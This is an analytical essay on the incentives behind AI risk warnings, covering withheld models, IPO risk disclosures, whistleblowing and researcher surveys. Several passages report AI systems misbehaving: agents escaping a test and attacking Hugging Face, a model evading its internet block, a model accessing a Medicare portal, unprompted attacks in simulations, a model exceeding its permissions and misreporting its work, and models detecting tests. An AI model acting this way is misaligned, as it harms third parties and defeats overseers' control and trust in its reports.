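In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable prose, because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the full version that November. Olson writes that nothing happened except more curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

The warning about GPT-2 was a clearer false alarm than most, because the feared harm did not appear even after OpenAI released the full model. But a small chance of serious harm could still have justified the delay, because holding back a research model for nine months had few downsides.

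In April 2026, Anthropic held back a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, which it said could find previously unknown flaws in many operating systems, browsers and other programs. It gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could secure their software first. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company points out that OpenAI soon released a security tool of its own and also restricted access to it. Altman was talking about a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. OpenAI may have copied the restriction because the danger was real or because the publicity had worked.

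The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview that month. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking, but they are less informative about how much damage a general release would have done. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. And AISI tested whether the model could break into a network,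 while Anthropic's most alarming claim was about flaws in software that millions of people use.

### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Companies often act before they know whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, as Reuters reported, and by early September it had concluded that the model was at that level. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, such a model could, with the right tools and access, find new flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help.

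A company could write that it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous whether it puts the chance at 2% or 60%. But the company also adds safeguards, and customers notice when a model starts refusing their requests, so its decision to treat the model as dangerous is clear. Making that decision at a 2% chance makes sense if missing a real danger would do at least 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to defend for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

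The classification also depends on how good the tests are. Once a model passes all the tests of dangerous capabilities that earlier models failed, the company can no longer rule the danger out, even if the model is only slightly more capable than the last one. Sceptics may then think the company is exaggerating the danger when it has only run out of good tests.

Outside evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra poses a real danger, although the evidence concerns the model's behaviour more than its skill. AISI found that the model was more likely than earlier ones to attack a software supplier in a simulation without being asked. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off for the test, so the figure does not describe the product customers use.

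High ratings could soon become routine. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 and rated both "critical" for hacking and "high" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters, and sold both models to ordinary subscribers. If every new model gets the top rating, the rating will do little to help people identify the most dangerous ones, just as a bank that reports every transfer does little to help investigators find the suspicious ones.

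### A warning written for lawyers

In late September 2026 Reuters described a draft prospectus for Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in which the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, about 80 of the draft's 261 pages dealt with risks, compared with 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The public version in October kept the warning, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks. The finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

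US law encourages AI companies to warn investors about the dangers of their models. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission, and warnings attached to a company's forecasts strengthen its defence. Congress enacted this protection in 1995, but the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, an older judge-made rule that protects forecasts accompanied by sufficient warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, recommends including such warnings in any offering document.

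In theory the warnings must be specific. Katten's *Recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* explains that companies get little protection from risk disclosures that would fit any business. In practice judges seem to be more lenient. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) analysed rulings on lawsuits over companies' forecasts and found that judges were less likely to call long, unspecific warnings inadequate. When judges did find fault, they most often complained that the company had left out an important risk. The study covered companies that investors had already sued, and it looked at regular reports instead of share offerings, but lawyers drafting a prospectus could reasonably conclude that long, unspecific warnings are safer than ones that leave out an important risk.

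Those lawyers face very uneven blame. Investors are unlikely to sue over a listed risk that never happens. But suppose leaving out a risk that does happen costs $100 million in a settlement, while an extra paragraph costs $10,000. By the threshold formula, the lawyers should include any risk with a probability above about one in 10,000.

The existential warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company's directors think extinction is, because "could pose" fits a 0.01% chance as well as a 10% chance. It is also weak evidence of marketing, because people from Anthropic had already signed a public letter about extinction in 2023, and investors would have had an obvious complaint if the prospectus had left the subject out.

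The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talking about existential risk had little consequence for Anthropic until its directors had to sign a document about it. Signing mostly makes it riskier to offer reassurance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

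Other parts of the prospectus provide better evidence for the marketing charge. Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also wrote that it expected "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. A careful seller is worth more if the technology is dangerous, so Anthropic gains from the danger even if its warnings are accurate.

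Anthropic's stock market debut doesn't show whether the danger attracted investors, as Ng's argument suggests. The company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70–78, and they closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The warnings clearly did not scare everyone away. But revenue in the first half of the year had grown by 1,300%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and that growth alone could explain the demand.

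Investors' estimates of the company's value also followed the financial news. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, then fell again when technology shares dropped. The existential warning had been in the news throughout, though some investors may have counted it against the company. Trevor Noren, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason" to question whether AI companies could keep growing. Research cited by Cazier and colleagues links longer risk sections to a higher cost of raising money.

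### Lapses and late disclosures

A company that admits to a danger may have to delay a product, answer regulators and defend itself in court. The company also does most of the testing, so it usually learns of a problem first, and its contracts may bar staff from talking about it. Suppose a company gets 10 units of blame for admitting a breach and 30 for hiding it and getting caught. If no law requires it to report the breach, staying silent brings less blame on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

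OpenAI was likely to be found out after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked the site on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. It said so publicly the next day. That was quick, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

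In another breach, an OpenAI system got into a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the public did not learn of it until September, a much longer delay. Slow detection or slow disclosure could explain the delay, but only slow disclosure would be playing the danger down. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that by late September OpenAI was reviewing its newer models' behavior during testing and expected that it might find more incidents. A company that is honest about everything it finds can still leave the public uninformed if it doesn't look very hard.

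OpenAI was quicker to disclose an incident on 20 September, when a model it was training without internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. It reported the incident five days later and included the embarrassing detail that it had taken about two and a half hours to stop the training run after its monitoring system raised the alarm. No victim had forced the disclosure, although journalists and politicians were already watching the company closely.

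Anthropic faces a different complaint, that it weakened its safety policy's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported.

Dropping the pledge changed the consequences of a warning, though it did not imply that the models were safer. Under the old policy, employees who found a dangerous ability might have halted their own company's work, which gave them a reason not to find one. Under the new policy, they can report it more freely, but outsiders learn less from the report because Anthropic gives up less by making it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about six weeks later, so it was still willing to hold a model back without the pledge.

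### What the warnings cost

A company's expensive decisions are better evidence of what it believes than its statements are. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond the work it had permission to do and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company using danger as advertising would rather say its model was too powerful than say it couldn't be trusted to describe its own work.

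The delay cost OpenAI some revenue, but a limited amount. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned. In October OpenAI had told investors that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. If the new model would have increased that by 5%, the delay cost roughly $120–320 million. The loss may have been smaller, because businesses might not have paid for a model that misreports its own work, and this gave OpenAI a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back.

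OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models after the 20 September incident. This may have set the company back more, since a pause can also delay every later model. Bloomberg calls the pause brief and reports that by mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

The cost to Anthropic of restricting Mythos Preview is harder to estimate. The company gave up sales to the general public, but it kept some large customers, and scarcity may have made others more eager to buy.

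Spending on safety is another possible test. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, which looks low for a company that warns of extinction. Computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research needs people more than chips. Anthropic gave no figure for total safety spending in its draft prospectus.

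### Powerful models and blameless companies

A company can overstate its models' power and understate its own mistakes at the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI told the public that the AGI era had begun, and the public also learned that one of OpenAI's systems had got into a Medicare portal three months earlier. A launch could not establish the first claim, because OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the more modest claim that the model "meaningfully approximates" AGI.

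The same account of an incident can exaggerate a model's danger and play down the company's responsibility. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors. Ng adds that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it", although nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall. The table shows how the same facts can make a model look impressive or a company look careless.

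| Subject | What the model did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Agents exploited unknown flaws and escaped from a test | OpenAI ran the agents on a network they could escape from, and took about a week to trace the attack to them |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | A model got around the block on its internet access | OpenAI left a gap in the block, and took about two and a half hours to stop the run after the alarm |
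| Safety tests, Anthropic's draft prospectus | Models may notice that someone is testing them | Anthropic sells models whose safety it cannot fully check |

Both versions are true, so a company can mislead people through emphasis alone. OpenAI published some of the unflattering details in the table, including how long it took to stop the September run. Researchers could measure any slant by comparing a company's account of an incident with an independent one and noting which details appear in only one. They could start with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports on it in August 2026. Incidents without an outside victim would be harder to study unless independent evaluators worked inside the companies.

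## Can researchers inside AI companies afford to warn?

Employees often learn about a dangerous model or a careless test long before outsiders do. In September 2026, several said publicly, while still employed, that AI might kill everyone. Accusing their own company of a particular lapse still looks much riskier than giving a general warning, and the law protects such accusations only in narrow circumstances.

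### What an employee pays

The villagers scold the shepherd boy only if no wolf comes. An employee who criticises her employer is punished at once, and she doesn't get her job back if she turns out to be right. This changes how likely a disaster must seem before she speaks. Suppose that speaking out would do her 100 units of harm in lost shares and job prospects, and that staying silent before a disaster would do her 400 in guilt and blame. She speaks if she puts the chance of disaster above 25%. If speaking would do her 500 units of harm, she keeps quiet even when she is certain the disaster will happen.

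The penalty for silence is also unusually small. Thousands of colleagues will have kept quiet too, so few people will ask why she in particular said nothing. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to ask, and her conscience is her only reason to speak.

Shares are often the largest part of what researchers give up by warning. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, or become theirs, only after they have worked there for a set time. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably kept their shares. Vesting may therefore delay warnings more than it prevents them. But shares typically vest in instalments over several years, so an employee who waits for one instalment soon has another to wait for.

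Leaving can also mean a long break from the field. Former employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said that six-month bans on joining a competitor were common and that senior researchers had one-year bans, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google keeps paying them during the ban, but a year is a long time to be away from AI research.

Employers can also fire people. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal covered OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, according to *AI #192*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter. A firing is evidence of a penalty for warning only if the warning caused it, and employer and employee often disagree about the cause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said the company had told him that a major reason was a memo about weak security that he shared with board members. OpenAI said his security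 concerns had not led to his departure.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

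The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. An employee with $2 million of vested shares who saw a 5% chance of losing them if she refused would face an expected loss of $100,000. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could also easily have mistaken a former employee's silence for satisfaction.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contract clauses to prevent criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal conduct, were not enough because much of what worried them was legal. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names.

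### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Two years later, a similar clause became public in Britain. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said that the clause had no exemption for whistleblowing and that he had formally complained about it in September without result. Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording.

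Google partly backed down. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had removed the lifetime ban on disparagement from the terms for new hires, though they still may not disparage the company while they work there. Existing contracts did not change. Employees told the Washington Post that they wanted the clause removed from those too, NDTV reports.

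One employee doubted that a court would enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause can intimidate employees even if it is unenforceable, because they would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. If a post on social media carried a 2% chance of having to spend £500,000 on lawyers and damages, it would have a high expected cost of £10,000.

### What the law protects

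In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any term of a worker's agreement to the extent that it would stop a *protected disclosure*, meaning whistleblowing that meets certain conditions. California passed a law for AI companies in 2025, SB 53, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill the same year, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
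|---|---|---|---|
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Workers in any industry | Crimes, breaches of the law, dangers to health or safety and similar failures | Employers and regulators, and the press under stricter conditions |
| SB 53 (California) | Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people in the company |
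| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

British law protects a worker only if she discloses information that she reasonably believes tends to show one of the listed failures. Liguori's objection to lawful military contracts might not qualify, and an opinion that a company is moving too fast might not either. A worker who goes to the press is normally protected only if she told her employer first or had grounds to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

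The British act covers dangers that are "likely" as well as those that already exist. In *Kraus v Penna*, a British appeal tribunal read "likely" in a neighbouring part of the act as more probable than not. If a researcher believes that a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, she has no protection when a tribunal asks whether a disaster is likely. She may have some when it asks whether people are in danger now, since a 10% chance of disaster is itself a danger. The stricter reading would require a probability above 50% even for harms that justify a warning at a far lower one.

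SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude many of the people who know most about a model. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did for three years at OpenAI, may not count as safety staff. The act does require large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The federal bill would protect more people, and they could not sign away that protection.

None of these laws fits what Coxon did. Whistleblower laws are better suited to people who expose something a company has done than to people who forecast where an industry is heading. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and he told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He therefore had no offence to report, and he published his warning on X instead of taking it to an official.

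### What a warning can earn

Coxon announced his resignation in a post on 8 September 2026, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The post had more than 115 million views a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council and called the companies "extremely reckless", according to news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

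Few warnings attract this much attention. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before without causing such a stir. For an employee deciding whether to speak, fame is a large but unlikely reward, like the publicity that economic forecasters compete for.

Giving up his Anthropic shares made Coxon more believable. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for it, because nobody could then accuse him of talking up their value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which probably made the sacrifice easier to afford. On 9 November he called the OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked money. People mocked him online, and within days he promised to give the shares' whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Boursorama's *"Dingue"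 de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when Anthropic went public later that month.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he meant what he said, but it does not make the forecast more accurate. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong. He wrote that AI developers believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and reaching 2030 without a disaster would not disprove that it could have happened. He therefore risks less blame for a false alarm than such a bold claim suggests. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to make models behave as intended, committed himself to a little more when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

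### Did speaking become cheaper?

Hubinger wrote this publicly within hours of Coxon's post, while still working for Anthropic. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Over the following days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Kirsch, then at DeepMind, wrote that he feared AI would kill us all.

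They had held these views before. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and spoke of "a bit of a dam break". This fits the theory of reputational herding, since the second person to speak does not risk being wrong alone. Each critic is also less likely to be fired when there are many. If a company were willing to fire at most ten people for speaking out, ten critics would all lose their jobs, but each of 500 would have only a 2% chance of being fired.

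Coxon may not deserve much of the credit, however. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had already called for a collective slowdown in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Nearly 1,000 staff at Google and OpenAI had signed another letter in March, against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The attack on Hugging Face had also frightened many researchers that summer. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his own call to slow down, and Altman soon endorsed it, so their employees could now ask for a slowdown without contradicting their boss.

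Criticising an employer remained riskier. Hubinger said he thought Anthropic was "trying its best", and most of the September warnings were about the whole industry. A month later Liguori said her colleagues were "scared of retaliation", and the two DeepMind employees who talked to the Washington Post about their contracts did so anonymously. Some people did criticise their employer by name. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly in the spring that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon.

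Protest may also achieve less than it once did. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after employees signed a petition, but in April 2026 it agreed to the new deal despite the March letter. Employees warn partly to influence decisions, so if they expect to be ignored, reducing the penalties for speaking may not be enough to make them speak. Some are organising to make their protests harder to ignore. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September and urged people who stayed in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage".

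### How many stay silent?

In October 2026 the communications firm Movchan Agency published a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42% gave fear of being blacklisted as a reason, and 40% gave fear of losing shares.

The figure deserves almost no weight unless the agency can show who answered and how it found them. An "AI worker" could be someone who trains frontier models or someone who adds chatbots to shopping websites, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond. A communications agency also benefits from a striking number. The headlines described silence about safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who once said nothing about an exaggerated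 sales claim.

Even a sound survey with this result would not show that AI companies are unusual. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) interviewed 40 employees from other industries, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. That sample is small too, but it suggests that most people in most offices have kept quiet about something. A more useful survey would compare how often AI staff and, say, engineers at an aircraft manufacturer stay silent about serious dangers.

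Researchers can ask employees about this without exposing anyone. In a *randomised response* survey, each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" incriminates nobody, because it may only reflect the coin. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who told the truth, so the real share is about 10 in 50, or 20%. The employer could run the survey itself, since it would learn the total but not the names.

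### Those who leave and those who stay

Public resignations are a poor guide to what the remaining staff believe. If ten researchers leave a company of 3,000, most of the others may be just as worried, or hardly any of them. People also leave for different reasons, so adding up resignations would mix several complaints. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over what she saw as a repeat of Facebook's mistakes, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*, and Liguori left over military work. Outsiders usually cannot check a departing employee's account. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee concedes that readers cannot verify how the essay describes private conversations, and asks them to weigh it accordingly.

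Volunteers are a biased sample for similar reasons. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published video testimonies from people in the field, and their makers concede that the sample is not representative. People who agree to appear on camera probably worry more than their colleagues or have less to lose.

Confidential interviews reach people who would not speak publicly. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of a report commissioned by the US government, who said the level of concern among staff at leading companies was "difficult to overstate". More recently, Qureshi reports that a writer who had long off-the-record conversations with researchers found that they admitted the risks but kept building. This supports Coxon's claim that the fear is sincere, at least among the people interviewed. It also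 suggests that fear of punishment is not the only thing keeping staff in their jobs. Some may think the benefits are worth the danger, or that a worried researcher does more good inside a company than outside it.

Resignations can also weaken support for caution inside the company. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers fear a disaster and ten of them resign in protest. The public hears ten warnings, but the share of researchers inside the company who are worried falls from 40% to 33%, and the next one who wants to delay a risky training run will have fewer allies.

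## What do safety advocates, sceptics and academics gain from alarm or calm?

People outside the AI companies also gain or lose depending on how dangerous AI seems. Safety advocates raise money to prevent a catastrophe, sceptics attract readers by doubting one, and many academics depend on the industry for grants, computing power and jobs. These interests are much easier to show than any effect they have on people's beliefs. The results of two large surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on extinction risk, mostly because the survey questions differed. Advocates and experts have both misjudged the speed of AI progress, but ordinary error could explain their mistakes just as well as incentives could.

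### Money, attention and blame

A group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its donors if they stopped believing one might happen. One of the largest donors is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen McAleese tallied the foundation's grants and estimated that it had spent roughly $336 million on AI safety by mid-2023.

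Industry has far more money. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies spent over $340 billion on AI in 2021, about a thousand times the foundation's total over several years. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. But the companies spent most of their money on staff, machines and buying other businesses, so the spending gap is weak evidence of who has more influence over opinion.

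Blame for a wrong forecast about extinction is uneven in an unusual way, because nobody would survive to blame a sceptic who had said that AI would not kill everyone. An advocate who says it will happen by 2030, however, can expect ridicule if it does not. Blame alone therefore gives people reason to stay calm or to warn without giving a date. Advocates' reasons to exaggerate come from rewards, such as donations, jobs and the publicity that also tempts economic forecasters to make bold predictions. Sceptics can be blamed too when the disaster is smaller. Anyone who had dismissed AI hacking as hype would have been open to criticism in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

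Some sceptics are more useful to AI companies than others. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, thinks the companies promise far too much, which is unwelcome to people selling shares in them. A sceptic who says AI is powerful but safe helps the companies more. Andrew Ng is closer to the second type, and his company teaches people to use AI, so he benefits if they are not afraid of it. Nobody has shown that this interest produced his opinion.

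Academics may also worry about what their colleagues think of them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered an AI Impacts survey in 2023 and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains of "baseless speculation about human extinction". A junior researcher who heard this from a professor might decide to keep quiet about extinction. But van Erven was making an argument about evidence, and scientists have to be able to call a claim speculative without anyone treating the criticism as punishment.

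### What funding can prove

Donors and employers choose people who already agree with them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and a foundation gives grants to 50 of those 200. Every grantee will sound alarmed, compared with a fifth of the field, even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, a company that hires optimists will have a staff that sounds calmer than the field. To find out whether money changes opinions, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, asking both groups for their views before and after the decision.

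Funding can still affect how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose an independent expert would warn 80% of the time if a danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. A listener who initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real should raise that to 47% after hearing the expert's warning. If the warning came instead from an advocate who would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, the listener should raise it only to 14%. The advocate's warning is weak evidence that the danger is real, but it isn't evidence that the danger is false. The listener should take more notice if she said that a particular danger was exaggerated, or if an industry-funded sceptic issued a warning.

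It is not always clear how someone's income biases their view of AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in the interviews Palisade Research published, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But Google, like other AI companies, has reasons both to play down the danger of AI and to talk it up.

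Some evidence on employers' influence comes from a University College London survey, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), that asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. Karanam, the main person who sorted the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share named extinction in industry and in universities. If company salaries made people calm about extinction, company researchers should have named it less often.

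Researchers in firms did differ from those in universities on other answers. They were more likely to think that the public worried too much about AI's risks, which suits their employers, but also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% in universities), which suits their employers less. Almost none of them named environmental harm, compared with 2% in universities. Their salaries may have influenced that, or people who dislike AI's energy use may avoid working for companies that build it. The numbers are also small. At most about 860 respondents worked outside universities, so at the universities' rate no more than about 17 of them would have named environmental harm.

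### Two surveys, two pictures

The research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. In its latest round, it asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them.

| | University College London | AI Impacts |
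|---|---|---|
| When they asked | June–July 2024 | December 2024 |
| Whom they invited | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online repository | 19,874 authors from six leading conferences and journals |
| Answers they analysed | 4,260 | 1,580 |
| What they asked | What one thing worries you most about AI? | How likely is extinction or a comparable loss of power? |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 10%, mean of 18% |

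The same person could contribute to both results. A researcher might think AI will almost certainly flood the internet with false information, see a 10% chance of extinction, and name false information as her main worry. She would then be among the 97% in the first survey, and her extinction estimate would equal the median in the second.

When AI Impacts asked its respondents about a list of dangers, they also put extinction well below the top. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

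The London figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Another 4% of answers went under "alignment and control", meaning whether AI does what people want, and fewer went under "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment". Together with existential risk, these five categories make up 12%, or less if some answers belong to several of them. Some people in the malicious-use category may also have had a catastrophe in mind, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Karanam notes that few respondents gave details. So although "only 3%" fairly describes how many chose existential risk as their top worry, it is a poor estimate of how many fear a catastrophe.

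Asking researchers for probabilities also has problems, partly because their answers depend on the wording. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. No one has shown that funding shifts forecasts by as much as this 56-year difference. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking experts for a single probability hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ.

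The median for extinction rose from 5% in the 2023 round to 10% in the latest, so headline writers could say that the estimated risk had doubled. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. In the latest round, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, just enough to make the median 10%.

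Neither survey provides much information about the people who did not respond. About 10% of those AI Impacts invited responded. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as the rest to answer AI Impacts, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%, and the median estimate would fall below 10%. The bias could just as easily run the other way, since AI Impacts believes that its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

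Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. As an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of AI Impacts' question from a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%.

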